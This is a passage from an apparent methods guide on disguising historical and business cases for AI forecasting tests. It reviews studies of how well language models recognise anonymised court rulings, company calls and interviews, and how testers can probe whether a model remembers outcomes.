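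The tester then has to combine the answers. Charpentier and Lison (2025), in *Stronger Re-identification Attacks through Reasoning and Aggregation*, had a small model fill in the masked details of 127 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. They repeated this in different orders and added up the probabilities the model gave to each answer. If three attempts produce "Challenger" at 0.3, 0.2 and 0.3, and a fourth produces "Columbia" at 0.6, this method picks Challenger, by 0.8 to 0.6. Combining the attempts raised the share of details recovered from 12.1% for the best single order to 14.5%, and a version of the model trained to reason reached 15.3%. These gains are modest, and the model could consult background documents, which a model in a foresight test normally lacks.

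The tester should ask the model under test all these questions, using the same settings as for the forecasts, and then ask stronger models. Testing stronger models provides a margin of safety, particularly if the tester wants to reuse the cases on next year's models. Raising the reasoning setting can provide a similar margin. In Wen and Li's study, GPT-5 Mini with web search identified 24.8% of the interviewees at its lowest reasoning setting and 38.7% at a high one.

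### What counts as a match

The tester needs marking rules before reading any answers. People's names are fairly easy to mark. In *Anonymity at Risk*, Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus (2023) gave each guess two scores. The first accepted a guess if any part of the name was right, and the second checked only the last name. They weighted the first score 0.35 and the second 0.65, so if the correct name were "George Orwell", "George Miller" would get 0.35 and "Max Orwell" would get 1.

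Events need rules of another kind. For the disguised Challenger file, they might look like this:

| The model's answer | Mark |
|---|---|
| The 1986 space shuttle accident | Exact |
| A NASA launch decision in the 1980s | Partial |
| The loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003 | Wrong event, same ending |
| The first Moon landing | Wrong event, different ending |

The third row is easy to overlook because, under the grades that Wang and colleagues use for their auditors, a wrong answer counts as LOW and the disguise passes. But Columbia also broke up and killed its crew of seven, so a model that mistakes the file for the Columbia case will correctly forecast deaths. The tester should therefore record the outcome of whichever event the model named, even if it was the wrong one.

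Some correct answers will be lucky guesses, and the tester needs to know how many. Nyffenegger and colleagues compared their models with two simple guessing methods, one that paired up names at random from a list of 50 and one that always gave the most common English names. No such list exists for events, but a tester can run the same probe on files about other disputes of the same kind, some of them invented, and count how often the model answers "Challenger". If it does so for 40% of those files and 45% of the time for the real one, then very little in the real file identifies the event, and the model often answers "Challenger" for any case in which managers overrule an engineer.

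In privacy research, a lucky guess does limited harm because the person guessing cannot rely on it. In a foresight test, it still spoils the result, because a model that assumes every worried engineer is Roger Boisjoly will predict a disaster in this case and score well. The baseline helps the tester distinguish a revealing detail, which rewriting can remove, from a habit of guessing Challenger, which requires adding comparison cases that ended well.

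### What 30 failures rule out

Suppose the model fails to name the event in 30 independent attempts. If its true chance of success is *p* each time, the probability of 30 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰. With *p* at 10%, this is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, so a model that recognises the case one time in ten would occasionally produce such a clean record. The usual convention is to rule out only those values of *p* that would make the record less than 5% likely:

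(1 − *p*)³⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 9.5%

Dividing three by the number of attempts gives a rough limit of 10%. Lowering the limit to 1% takes 299 attempts with no successes.

A 10% recognition rate can matter in practice. If the tester collects ten forecasts for the case, each in a new session, there is a 65% chance that the model recognises the event in at least one.

If the tester made all the attempts on one case, the limit applies to that case. If the tester probed 30 cases once each, it applies to the share of cases the model would recognise, and the result is compatible with the model reliably recognising two or three in every 30 cases of a larger set. The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent, but repeated questions to one model are not. If a particular wording never leads the model to recognise the event, 3,000 attempts with that wording will fail too.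 Varying the wording helps, but all the attempts still draw on the same training, so the real uncertainty is larger than the formula gives.

A disguise that works on average can still fail completely on one case. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a test on five scientific disputes, three from history and two made up. A model with 20 billion parameters had to say which of two rival accounts was a reinterpretation of the other's findings. It was right 87% of the time with the real names and 48% after renaming, where guessing would score 50%. But on Einstein's relativity it stayed at 100%, because the formula (1 − *v*²)^(−1/2) is recognisable whatever the symbols are called.

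The same test also shows a problem with using task accuracy to check for recognition. Accuracy on the two made-up disputes fell from 83% to 25% after renaming, although the model could not have read about them. Renaming must have made the task harder in some way unrelated to recognition, so the fall on the historical disputes is not good evidence that the model had stopped recognising them.

### Court rulings and company calls

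In 2023, Nyffenegger and colleagues concluded that the risk of language models identifying people in masked court rulings was minimal for now. They ran models on 7,673 rulings that the Swiss Federal Supreme Court had issued in 2019 with the parties' names removed. The court checked the guesses, since nobody else knew all the answers. Only two small models, both trained on legal text, got anyone right, and they identified a single person. The researchers also gave GPT-4 the 50 rulings on which other models had made the most plausible guesses, and it kept answering that the person was not in the text.

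Models did far better on Wikipedia biographies with the subject's name masked. Larger models, longer extracts and training to follow instructions all helped. The researchers also matched seven rulings to newspaper coverage by hand. When they supplied the articles, models could identify the defendants. This suggests that the first result depended heavily on the text available to the models. Most people in Swiss court rulings are obscure, and few documents connect their names with the facts of the case. A famous decision such as the Challenger launch is more like a Wikipedia biography, because thousands of documents connect Challenger's name with its story.

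In 2025, Lopez-Lira and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o could recognise disguised company documents. They took chief executives' opening statements from investor calls between 2006 and 2023, disguised them by the neutering method, and asked GPT-4o for the company, quarter and year. One statement came from Ethan Allen, an American furniture company. It no longer contained any names, places, dates or figures, but GPT-4o still correctly identified the company and the date, the first quarter of 2018.

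The company could be identified from details left in the text, which mentions design centres, a retail network with its own backlog of orders, and earnings that had benefited from a change in the tax laws. An analyst who followed American furniture shops might have inferred the same answer without remembering the call. Whether the model inferred the answer or remembered it makes little difference to a foresight test, because once it knows the company, anything else it has learned about that company can affect the forecast.

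The results varied greatly with the text and the company:

| Disguised text given to GPT-4o | Companies | Correctly named |
|---|---|---|
| Opening statement of a call | Apple, Meta and Microsoft | 100% |
| | Nvidia, Google, Tesla and Amazon | 85–94% |
| | Large companies | 66% |
| | Medium-sized companies | 41% |
| | Small companies | 31% |
| A month of headlines, at least ten | The seven famous companies above | 70% |
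| | Largest tenth by market value | 56% |
| A single headline | Largest tenth by market value | 7.5% |

The scores for dates show how much depends on the marking. GPT-4o gave the right quarter and year for 93% of Apple's calls but only 1.4% of Microsoft's. Yet it gave the right year for 62% of Microsoft's calls, so picking the quarter at random would have made the full answer right about 15% of the time. A score so far below chance points to a mismatch in the answer key. Companies usually discuss a quarter's results in the following quarter. If the key used the date of the call and GPT-4o gave the quarter under discussion, its answers would nearly always be marked wrong, except for Apple, whose financial year makes the two labels agree. This explanation is a guess, but if it is right, GPT-4o identified the dates of far more calls than its score suggests.

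Given single headlines, the model named the right company 7.5% of the time, only slightly better than the 7.0% it would have scored by always naming the company with the most headlines. Picking one of the 71 companies at random would score about 1.4%.

Lopez-Lira and colleagues also reduced each headline to one sentence about its likely effect on the company and masked that sentence. For example, the launch of Amazon's Kindle in Mexico became a statement that the firm could gain revenue from new customers in an unnamed place. GPT-4o still named Apple for 46% of the sentences drawn from Apple's news. But it also named Apple for 39% of those from after its knowledge cutoff, when it could not have read the news. Much of its success is probably due to a tendency to answer "Apple" when a text is vague.

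### Choosing among four companies

Newer models also recognise disguised cases, according to *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues, November 2026), a study of stock trading. The study used 400 summaries of news from the third quarter of 2025 about companies in the S&P 500, with company names, ticker symbols, people, dates and every mention of a price move removed. For each summary, the model had to pick the company described from four of similar size in the same sector.

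The commercial models picked the right company out of four in 62 to 74% of cases, and Laya, an open-weight model, did so in 32%. Random guessing should be right 25% of the time, but the researchers used a baseline of 28%, which someone could reach by knowing only how much news each company usually generates. They had chosen the three wrong companies to match the right one in how much news they generate. If they had drawn the wrong companies at random, someone with the same knowledge would have scored 36%, because the right company always has news.

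These percentages are not comparable with those for GPT-4o, which had to name the company unaided. A simple correction is to assume that the model either recognises the company or guesses correctly at the baseline rate of 28%. If it recognises a share *k*, its score is *k* + 0.28(1 − *k*). Scores of 74% and 62% then imply that the models recognised about 64% and 47% of the companies, while Laya's 32% implies about 6%. The correction is rough, because a model can also rule out some of the four options without recognising the right one, but it suggests that the commercial models recognised about half of the companies or more.

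A model that can name a company does not necessarily remember what its shares did. Dehkordi and colleagues give three reasons to think the commercial models' apparent skill at reading news did not come from recognising companies. Laya showed the same pattern of results, although it recognised hardly any companies. Putting the names back did not improve the forecasts of the model that recognised the most companies. The commercial models' results also got worse in the later test period, as the other methods' results did, which would be odd if they had already seen that period. The researchers say none of this directly tests memory. All the models were released after the news was published, and their makers have not disclosed the training data.

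### Interviews with the names removed

Company news may be unusually easy to recognise, because so many people write about the same few hundred firms. Wen and Li tested less famous subjects, building 822 synthetic interviews around real people who had answered questions from the public on Reddit. They removed the speakers' names and other direct identifiers. Three open-weight models without web search identified 15 to 28% of the speakers, while the older GPT-4.1 Mini identified 2.8%. With search, the five best set-ups identified 47 to 48%.

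Even with a search engine, Kimi K3 often started from memory, searching for the right name before any result had mentioned it. When the researchers removed the search engine and repeated the test on those interviews, the model still identified 81% of the speakers.

They then tried stronger disguises on 143 interviews, using twelve set-ups, all but one of which could search the web:

| Version of the interview | Average share identified |
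|---|---|
| Original, without direct identifiers | 75.1% |
| Remaining names masked by software | 62.0% |
| Names masked and text paraphrased | 45.9% |
| Identifying details replaced with false ones | 34.2% |

After software had masked the remaining names, at least one set-up still identified the speaker in 85.3% of the 143 interviews. The researchers had picked these from the interviews that at least one set-up could already identify, so the rate for all 822 would be much lower. Kimi K3 alone also scored 85.3%, so either the other eleven set-ups identified nobody that it had missed, or the paper gives Kimi K3's score in place of the combined one. The true combined rate is therefore at least 85.3%.

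False details more than halved the average identification rate, but at least one set-up still identified the speaker in 99 of the 143 interviews. Several of the models that reason at length noticed the contradictions and attributed them to transcription errors, much as o3 did with the founder whose jobs seemed to be in the wrong order. A false detail is therefore weak protection if the true details around it all point to the same event. GPT-4.1 Mini, the only set-up without search, fell from 11.2% to 5.6%, but it is too weak to show what a current model could do from memory.

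### Why neutered news seemed anonymous

Mullins, by contrast, found that models did no better than chance on over 500,000 neutered news articles. Lopez-Lira and colleagues used the same general approach, but their models identified most of the large companies. The two results conflict less than they appear to.

Length accounts for a good part of the difference. A typical news item reports one event, such as a director selling shares, and resembles many others once the names are removed. A chief executive's statement covers products, regions, problems and plans, and each of these narrows down which company it could be. GPT-4o's scores also rose with the amount of text, from 7.5% on one headline to 56% on a month of headlines for companies of comparable size. A case file for a foresight test is usually longer than either a news item or a chief executive's statement.

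Recognition rates also depend on the mix of companies. Hundreds of thousands of articles will be mostly about little-known firms, while the highest published rates are for Apple and its peers. Even when given full statements, GPT-4o named only 31% of small companies.

Neutering already tests each text on an auditing model, so a low recognition rate afterwards is partly built in, at least for models that resemble the auditor. The real test is whether a different and stronger model also fails to recognise the text. Mullins's further comparisons found that neutering hardly changed the tone that models read in an article, but they used only the articles that remained unidentified. Wen and Li's sample of 143 had the opposite bias, since it left out every interview on which all the set-ups had failed.

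The remaining differences lie in the models and the questions. The Swiss study relied largely on models that are tiny by current standards, and GPT-4 refused to guess. Dehkordi and colleagues gave four names to choose from, which makes success easier. Wen and Li explicitly told their agents to find the person and usually gave them a search engine. A tester who wants to know what the forecasting model recognises unaided should look first at the results without search.

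None of these percentages comes from political, military or medical decisions. If the same factors apply there, almost all of them make a famous decision easier to recognise, because its file is long, full of particular circumstances and about an event the model has read about many times. The results for Apple would then be a better guide than those for routine news. Results for a little-known decision by a town council, described in two pages, might be closer to those for the single headline.

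### What a failed probe leaves open

If a model answers the probe correctly, the disguise has failed, but a wrong answer doesn't prove that the disguise has worked. Lopez-Lira and colleagues make this point about every test of memory, since one prompt may retrieve knowledge that another does not. In their own tests, GPT-4o's answers for Apple's share price at the end of a month were off by an average of 36%, but the error fell to 6% when they first gave it the prices for the two previous months. Part of that drop is ordinary extrapolation, because share prices seldom change much in a month. But the extra prices also helped GPT-4o predict the direction of the change correctly in 84% of months, up from 73%. With the same help, it was right only 56% of the time after its knowledge cutoff, based on ten months of data. The extra prices therefore seem to have helped it recall information it had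 stored.

A model that fails to name the event in a probe may still remember how it ended when it makes its forecast. In the probe, the model has to name the event. In the forecasting prompt, it has to predict what will happen to a seal, a ship or a currency, and that question or a long case file may bring back the ending without the name. ABFER's *Discussion*, a set of slides from a 2026 finance conference, raises this objection to a test that measured memory with one prompt and forecasts with another. A poor score on the memory question does not rule out that the forecasting prompt triggers a memory. The probe can also overstate recognition, since a model that names the event when forced to guess may not have thought of it while forecasting.

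A tester who keeps only the cases that no model recognised still cannot be certain that the models aren't relying on what they already know. Lopez-Lira and colleagues argue that a model may still draw on its knowledge of the industry or the period. To test this, they asked GPT-4o to assign the one-sentence summaries to one of five industries. It was right for 62% of those about consumer firms, against a chance rate of 20%, which they take as evidence that models can still use such knowledge. But it scored below 20% on technology, health and manufacturing, and about 25% overall, whereas always choosing "other" would have scored 52%. It seems to have been biased towards answering "consumer". The argument does not depend on this experiment, though, because a model can apply what it learned from the 2008 crash to any housing boom.

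The tester can at least check whether the probe can detect recognition. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026), which concerns privacy tests under European data protection guidelines, notes that a failed attempt to identify someone may mean the data are safe or the test was too weak. It calls for such tests to be validated like any other measurement method. For a foresight test, the simplest validation is to run the same probe on a version of the file with only the names changed. If the model names Challenger from that version but not from the full disguise, the probe works and the extra rewriting has had an effect. If the model names it from neither, the tester has learned nothing about the disguise and needs better prompts or a stronger model.

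## Finding out whether the model knows the outcome

A model can recognise a case without knowing how it ended, like the role-player in Green's study who recognised the British Steel decision. It can also have a good idea of the ending without being able to name the event. A tester therefore needs an outcome probe as well, a separate question that asks the model what it knows of the real outcome. There are four possibilities:

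| Recognises the case? | Knows the ending? | What the score reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Memory |
| Yes | No | Forecasting, helped or misled by other knowledge of the event |
| No | Only how such cases usually end | General experience, some of it hindsight |
| No | No | Forecasting from the case file |

Remembering a few outcomes is enough to make a model look skilled. Suppose a model remembers how six of 30 cases ended. If its Brier score is 0.01 on those six and 0.24 on the other 24, its average is 0.194. That looks clearly better than the 0.25 it would get by always answering 50%, but its score was only slightly better than 0.25 on the cases it had to forecast.

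Recognising an event without knowing its outcome distorts the test less, but it still gives the model information beyond the file. If the model can tell that the launch in the file is famous, it can guess that the launch went badly, because few people write about launches that go well. It may also bring in outside facts about the people and the period, some of which the decision-makers knew and some of which came out only later. Recognition can lower the score as well as raise it, since a model that partly recalls an event may recall it wrongly.

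Knowing how such cases usually end is the hardest of the four to judge. A model may have learned from many accidents that rubber seals work badly in the cold. Engineers knew this in 1986, so using it is part of foresight. But the model may also have learned, from books written after 1986, that managers who overrule their engineers come to regret it. That lesson helps the model answer the question about Challenger's seals but misleads it on the one about ice on the launch pad, where the worried engineers turned out to be wrong. Neither probe will detect this kind of knowledge, because the model is not remembering a particular event.

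### Asking what happened

The simplest way to check whether a model knows the outcome is to give it the real names and date, without the case file, and ask what happened. If the model still does not know, there is little for the disguise to hide, but if it does, the foresight test depends on the disguise preventing the model from recognising the case.

*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) describes a simple version for share prices, in which the prompt contains only a company's name, its ticker symbol and a date. The researchers record the probabilities the model gives to "up", "down" and "unknown" as the first word of its answer. From these they calculate a measure that is close to one when the model commits to a direction, whether its recall of the outcome is real or mistaken. For the shuttle launched on 28 January 1986, the three answers could be "lost", "returned safely"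 and "unknown". If a model's maker does not reveal these probabilities, a tester can ask the question many times and count the answers.

A tester can also score the model's answers to the outcome probe as if they were forecasts, and compare that score with the score for its forecasts from the case file. *AI and Exchange Rate Predictability* (2026) similarly benchmarks a model's real forecasts against an investment portfolio built entirely from what the model remembers of past currency returns. If the model does no better with the case file than without it, the test has given no evidence that the model can reason from the file.

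A model may say it knows an outcome when it does not, so the tester also needs placebo questions, which ask about events that never happened. Suppose the tester asks about 40 real outcomes and 40 placebos, and the model gives a definite answer to 24 of the real questions and 20 of the placebos. It made up answers to half of the placebos. If it also makes up answers for half of the real outcomes it does not know, it knows roughly eight of the 40 and made up the other 16 answers.

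### RehearsalBench's check on real organisational changes

The fullest published use of placebos in a foresight test is in RehearsalBench. Siddiqui and Perera ranked 12 models by how well they forecast the effects of changes in simulated bank call centres, where the models had no outcome to remember. They then ranked the same models on real organisational changes to see whether the two rankings agreed. The comparison would mean little if a model did well on the real changes only because it remembered the results.

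At least one model had flagged the source of 37 of the 38 candidate changes, but ten still passed that first screen, so the screen must have allowed some recognition. The final set of 33 consisted of those ten and the 23 that had been disguised more heavily. Sixteen came from software teams that had adopted AI coding tools, nine from government contact centres, six from randomised workplace trials and two from an American bank.

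Siddiqui and Perera then ran a preregistered outcome probe. They asked each model directly about each outcome and mixed in two kinds of placebo question. Some named the same organisation and type of change, but gave a date two or three years from the real one, when nothing had changed. Others described a plausible change that never took place. The prompt did not identify the placebos.

The probe suggested prior knowledge in 29 of the 396 pairs of a model and a change (12 models, 33 changes), or about 7%, mostly involving published trials. This makes sense, because a trial's main result is in its summary and in every article about it, while few people write about the average waiting time at one contact centre. Siddiqui and Perera did not run these 29 pairs, and scored each model only on the changes that remained. This keeps more data than dropping a change for every model whenever the probe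 flags it for one.

It does mean that different models face different sets of changes, and some sets may be easier than others. To allow for this, they scored a standard forecast of no effect on each change and subtracted that score from the model's. The correction is sensible but incomplete, because two changes on which the standard forecast scores the same can still differ in how much a good forecaster could have foreseen.

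The two rankings agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.92, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. The researchers then repeated the check after removing, for each model, every change whose source that model had identified, whether or not it seemed to know the result. The correlation fell to 0.83, which is a small drop compared with the uncertainty, since the 95% interval for the first figure ran from 0.50 to 0.92.

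The order of these decisions matters because researchers who have seen some results can choose the most favourable analysis, even unintentionally. They fixed the test plan and the criteria for agreement on 29 October 2026, before running the benchmark, and the heavier disguise before seeing any scores on the real changes. But they specified the final set of 33 changes, and the check that gave 0.83, on 2 November, after they had the benchmark results. To pick changes that would give a favourable result, they would have needed some idea of how the models scored on those changes as well as the benchmark ranking, and the paper does not report whether any of those scores were available by then.

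The agreement between the two rankings is decent evidence that memory did not reorder the models. A model that did well on real changes because it remembered them should rank higher on those than on the simulated ones. Most models moved by one place at most, and the largest shift was Claude Sonnet 5.5's drop from second to fifth. But a ranking cannot show whether memory raised all the scores together. More capable models may also remember more, in which case memory would inflate their scores on real changes without changing the order.

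### Remembering an outcome or having an opinion about a name

A model may be sure that Nvidia's shares rose in a certain quarter because it remembers that quarter, or simply because it thinks well of Nvidia. In their correction for AI stock traders, Li and colleagues call the second a "brand prior" and try to separate it from memory. They ask the model about the same company on 12 dates between 2006 and 2015, and measure how uncertain it is each time. If *p* is the probability it gives to a rise, the uncertainty is

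*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

*H* is 1 when *p* is 50%, 0.47 when *p* is 90%, and 0.08 when *p* is 99%. A model with a fixed opinion about a company should be about equally sure on every date. If its certainty varies a lot from date to date, it probably remembers some quarters and not others. The correction is therefore larger for companies whose *H* varies more.

The method can miss a model that remembers the outcomes, because *H* does not depend on the direction of the answer. A model that is 95% sure of a rise in one quarter and 95% sure of a fall in the next has an *H* of 0.29 both times. If it remembered every quarter perfectly, its *H* would never vary, and the method would classify it as a model with a fixed opinion and correct nothing. A safer check is whether the answers follow the real outcomes from one date to the next, since a fixed opinion would produce the same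 answer every time.

The same check works outside finance. A tester who wants to know whether a model has memorised that a government fell after a devaluation can also ask about earlier crises that the government survived. A model that only associates the country with instability will answer that the government fell in all of them. The placebos in RehearsalBench that kept the organisation but changed the date probably detect this too.

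Li and colleagues want to leave a model's opinions alone because they consider them part of legitimate reasoning, but in a foresight test an opinion may contain hindsight. Nvidia's present reputation rests largely on what it did after 2015. A model's view of NASA's attitude to risk comes from literature written after the loss of two shuttles, whereas in January 1986 the agency had completed 24 safe shuttle flights. A model that expects NASA to be careless is using later knowledge, even if it retains no details of Challenger.

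### Comparing named and disguised versions

Instead of asking what a model knows, a tester can measure how much the names affect its forecasts. The model gets the same file twice, in separate sessions, once with the real names and once in disguise. Cuccarese (2026), in *Epistemic Blinding*, turns this into a set procedure for data tables:

1. Replace each name with a code, such as "Gene_088", and use the same code wherever the name occurs.
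2. Look for figures that reveal the name anyway, and then rescale, group or drop them.
3. Shuffle the rows.
4. Give the coded and the named versions to the same model in fresh sessions.
5. Compare the answers, and then translate the codes back.

In the main experiment, Claude was given seven measurements for each of 100 genes and asked to pick the 20 most promising targets for a cancer drug using only those measurements. It did this both with the genes' names shown and with codes in their place. Across four cancers, the two lists shared 84% of their entries on average, so the names changed about three choices in 20. Both lists always contained the same number of genes that approved drugs already target. In colorectal cancer, the gene KRAS ranked first under its own name and fifth as Gene_088. Claude justified the higher rank by saying that KRAS had "proven therapeutic tractability", meaning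 that drugs can act on it, but the data did not include this information. In a second experiment, on picking undervalued shares, showing the ticker symbols changed an average of seven choices out of 20 over five runs.

Some of these changes may have nothing to do with names, because a model can give different answers to the same prompt. Cuccarese ran the model only once on each version of each cancer. A tester should run both versions several times and check that the answers differ more between versions than between runs of the same version.

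The coded version may also have let Claude recognise KRAS. Cuccarese notes that a mutation rate of 42% in colorectal cancer practically identifies the gene, and that figure was in the data. A table in the paper quotes Claude's reasons for Gene_088, which mention mutations at codon 12 and in a "GTPase domain". Both are well-known facts about KRAS, but neither is among the seven measurements. If the table is accurate, Claude had recognised the gene, and the comparison understates its prior knowledge.

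Cuccarese says the procedure shows how much a name matters, not which answer is better. A foresight test has an answer key, so the tester can see which version scores higher, but the gap can have several causes. The real name may lead the model to recall the outcome, an opinion, or facts that people at the time also knew, such as Thiokol's record as a supplier. The disguise may also have damaged the file. A gap of any size is therefore hard to interpret, though a large one is a reason to look further.

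### SocietyBench's small gap

When Wang and colleagues put the real names and dates back into the five events of SocietyBench, the score on probability questions rose by only 1.0 point out of 100 on average. They conclude that the models' judgements do not depend on memorised identities. The rise could also be small because the models had already recognised the events despite the disguise, or because the events happened too late for the models to have read about them.

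The real names would have added no information if the models had already recognised the disguised events. The audit does not rule this out, because an event can pass even if an auditor has named its general class. But the models cannot have got most of their answers by recognising the events. The six models averaged 67 on the disguised events, so their probabilities were on average 33 percentage points from the truth. If the one-point gain applies to the same six models, they averaged only about 68 with the real names. They were also worse at confirming things that had happened (60.3) than at rejecting things that had not (76.1), whereas a model that remembered the events should have been able to confirm them.

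So the models probably did not remember the answers to most of the questions. This is not very surprising, because there are 25,364 probability questions in each language and many concern small details, such as whether something happened within a particular week. A model could remember that a court upheld a ban without remembering such details. If the real names added ten points on the tenth of the questions that concern the main outcomes, and nothing on the rest, the average gain would be 1.0 points. The questions in a foresight test about a decision are mostly about main outcomes, so the low average gain may not apply to it.

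The average also covers five events, and the paper does not give the gain for each. A gain of nine points on one event and a loss of one point on each of the other four would produce the same average.

The third explanation depends on the dates, but Wang and colleagues list neither the dates of the events nor the models' cutoffs. The forecasts about the Trump tariffs span 2,930 days (about eight years), and the paper appeared in August 2026, so the first forecast must date from the summer of 2018 or earlier. Current models' training data certainly covers the early years of the tariffs. The other events are less clear. For example, the US Supreme Court upheld the law against TikTok in January 2025. A model with GPT-5.1's cutoff of September 2024 would have no training data on that ruling, but a model trained into 2026 could have a lot.

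If only a quarter of the questions concerned events before the cutoffs, an average gain of one point would mean a gain of four points on those. Researchers can check this by separating the questions settled before each model's cutoff from those settled after it, and calculating the effect of the names on each group. They can also compare models with different cutoffs. *AI and Exchange Rate Predictability* compares GPT-3.5 with GPT-4o, because a newer model that relies on memory should outperform the older one in the period covered only by its own training data.

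One result in SocietyBench is worth checking in this way. Forecasts should get easier as a story goes on and the file gets longer, and for five of the six models they did. Gemini 3.5 Flash did worse on later dates, averaging 75.1 on the earliest third and 69.6 on the latest. Wang and colleagues call this a quirk of the model. We would also expect this pattern from a model that had read about the beginning of these events but not the end, although one model's results are weak evidence.

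They also checked whether the models were repeating real dates from memory. When they re-scored the predicted dates as if the models had answered on the real calendar, the scores collapsed, so the models were working with the shifted dates. But a model that recognised the event could still use its memory. If it remembered that a ruling came 40 days after a hearing, it could add 40 days to the hearing date in the file, because the date shift preserves the interval.

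### A third version without the evidence

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* presented each scientific dispute in three versions: named, renamed and bare. The bare version was renamed and also left out the statistics on how well each account fitted the data. The model answered 12 times for each version of each dispute, and guessing would score 50%.

| Dispute | Named | Renamed | Bare |
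|---|---|---|---|
| Relativity or Lorentz's aether | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals or twinned crystals | 100% | 50% | 42% |
| Dark energy or grey dust | 67% | 42% | 50% |
| Two invented disputes | 83% | 25% | 38% |
| All five | 87% | 48% | 53% |

Renaming lowered the model's score by 25 points on the three historical disputes combined (from 89% to 64%) and by 58 points on the invented ones, where there was nothing to remember. This fits poorly with the researchers' view that the model behaves as though it were recalling the answers rather than judging.

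The overall score of 48% is close to what guessing would give because it combines a perfect score on relativity with 35% on the other four disputes, which is worse than guessing. The model could still recognise relativity from its algebra.

The bare version is still useful in foresight tests because it can reveal a model that is relying on the type of story. For Challenger, the tester could cut the temperatures, laboratory tests and flight records from the disguised file, leaving only the engineers' objection, the customer's displeasure and the question. If the model gives a 90% chance of disaster with the evidence and 88% without it, it is not using the evidence. A second bare file, about an objection that proved groundless, would show whether the model predicts disaster every time.

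### Changing only the date

In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) keep the evidence the same and change the date. They gave models the American interest rate, growth and inflation on a past day and asked for a forecast one year ahead. One version of the prompt gave the real date as today's date, such as 15 May 2005, and the other gave 15 February 2030 with the same three figures. In both versions, they told the model to use no knowledge from after May 2002, three years before the real date, apart from those figures. A model that followed this instruction would have no other information about 2005 or 2030, so its forecasts should be much the same in both versions.

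Kimi-K2 Instruct, Qwen3 Instruct and DeepSeek-V3.1 were tested on 80 dates between 2005 and 2025, with 100 forecasts for each version. All three failed on interest rates, inflation and growth, by a margin far too large to be chance. The gaps were especially noticeable around the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009 and the pandemic of 2020.

In November 2008, the interest rate was 1%, growth was 0.8% and inflation was 3.7%. When the prompt gave the real date, the models usually treated these figures as the start of a recession, but when it gave the date as 2030, they focused more on inflation. Kimi often referred openly to events it was supposed to ignore. DeepSeek more often gave plausible economic reasons for expecting a recession, so a reader who saw only that answer would have had no reason to suspect hindsight. Comparing it with the 2030 forecast revealed the hindsight, because DeepSeek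 had drawn a different conclusion from the same numbers.

This does not prove that the models used the outcome. The instruction for November 2008 ruled out everything after November 2005, so a model would fail the test if it knew about the banking failures of September 2008, which any forecaster at the time also knew about. Eliseev and Seleznev call this context bias, as opposed to lookahead bias, which comes from knowing the future. They read a sample of the answers for two of the dates and found hardly any direct references to events after the forecast date. Elsewhere they did find a clear case, a forecast dated August 2008 in which Qwen3 mentioned the sharp fall in oil prices of late 2008 and early 2009.

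In a second test, they moved the limit to the forecast date itself, so that the model could use what people knew at the time. The models failed this test too, but either kind of bias could explain the failure. A complete case file reduces this ambiguity in a foresight test. If the file describes the bank failures, recalling them helps a model less, and any remaining gap between results for the real and fake dates is more likely to come from later knowledge.

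A model's forecasts might also change with the date for no good reason. To check this, Eliseev and Seleznev set the limit at August 2025, close to the models' release, and varied the date of the forecast up to 2035. The forecasts changed much less than they had between the real and fake dates, with a few exceptions, such as Qwen3's growth forecasts, which sometimes depended on the time of year. Comparing each real date with the same month of 2030 removed that effect and still left a large gap between the forecasts.

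The same method can test a disguise. The tester keeps the invented names in the Challenger file and runs it with the shifted date, with 28 January 1986, and with a few other January dates from the 1980s. The other dates show how much the forecast depends on the period. If the predicted chance of disaster rises only for 28 January 1986, the model has connected the date with the accident despite the invented names, and the tester should use relative time instead.

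## Checking that the disguised case is still the same decision

A disguise that removes the evidence along with the identity of the event can pass every recognition probe and still be useless for testing foresight. The tester therefore has to check that the disguised case is still the same decision, as well as whether the model recognises it.

### What disappears along with a name

Removing names from a case also removes knowledge that people at the time were entitled to use. In *Anonymization and Information Loss*, Ke Wu, Baozhong Yang and their co-authors give the example of layoffs, which mean different things at a failing firm and a thriving one. The failing firm may be running out of money, while the thriving one may only be closing a weak division. Someone who reads that "Company A" will cut 2,000 jobs can't tell which kind of firm it is. Figures are also hard to interpret without the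 name, since an annual income of $10 million would be dismal for Apple but excellent for a company that had never made a profit.

In a file about a devaluation, a careless disguise could remove several kinds of knowledge:

| | Original file | Disguised file | What the reader can no longer judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | A minister who has twice promised not to devalue | "The minister" | How betrayed voters will feel |
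| Magnitudes | Reserves that cover three weeks of imports | "Limited reserves" | How soon the money runs out |
| Place | An island that imports most of its food | "A small country" | How fast food prices will rise |
| Period | Years in which most wages rise automatically with prices | No date | Whether wages and prices will push each other up |
| Law and morals | Pensioners who may not hold foreign currency | "Savers" | Who will be harmed, and whether they can avoid it |

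The last row matters most for ethical decisions. If a file on a drug trial replaces "prisoners" with "participants", the model has no reason to predict a scandal over consent and can't identify the people at risk.

Removing a company's name can also remove background the reader needs to understand the decision, but the tester can often restore that background without the name. For example, if the case involves layoffs, the tester can describe the company as "Company A, which has lost money for six quarters and must repay a large loan in March" to help the reader interpret them. The added facts must come from what people knew at the time, and each one is also a new quasi-identifier, a detail that could help the model recognise the case when combined with others.

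### Credit downgrades that the model could not remember

In a study first posted in November 2025 and since revised, Wu and colleagues measured this loss where memory could hardly affect the result. They took 2,488 transcripts of calls between American companies and investors from November 2023 to December 2024. GPT-4o mini, whose stated cutoff is October 2023, read each one and gave the probability that the rating agency S&P would downgrade the company within twelve months. A downgrade means the agency has become less confident that the company will repay its debts.

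The model rated each call in its original form and in two anonymised versions. For one version, a program replaced names, dates and figures with numbered placeholders. For the other, the researchers used neutering. They compared the versions by calculating how much more often S&P downgraded companies when the model's score was one standard deviation higher, after allowing for size, debt, profits and similar factors.

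| Version of the transcript | GPT-4o mini can name the company | Extra downgrades for a score one standard deviation higher |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Name is in the text | 6.1 percentage points |
| Names, dates and figures replaced | 67% | 4.7 percentage points |
| Neutered | 9% | 4.9 percentage points |

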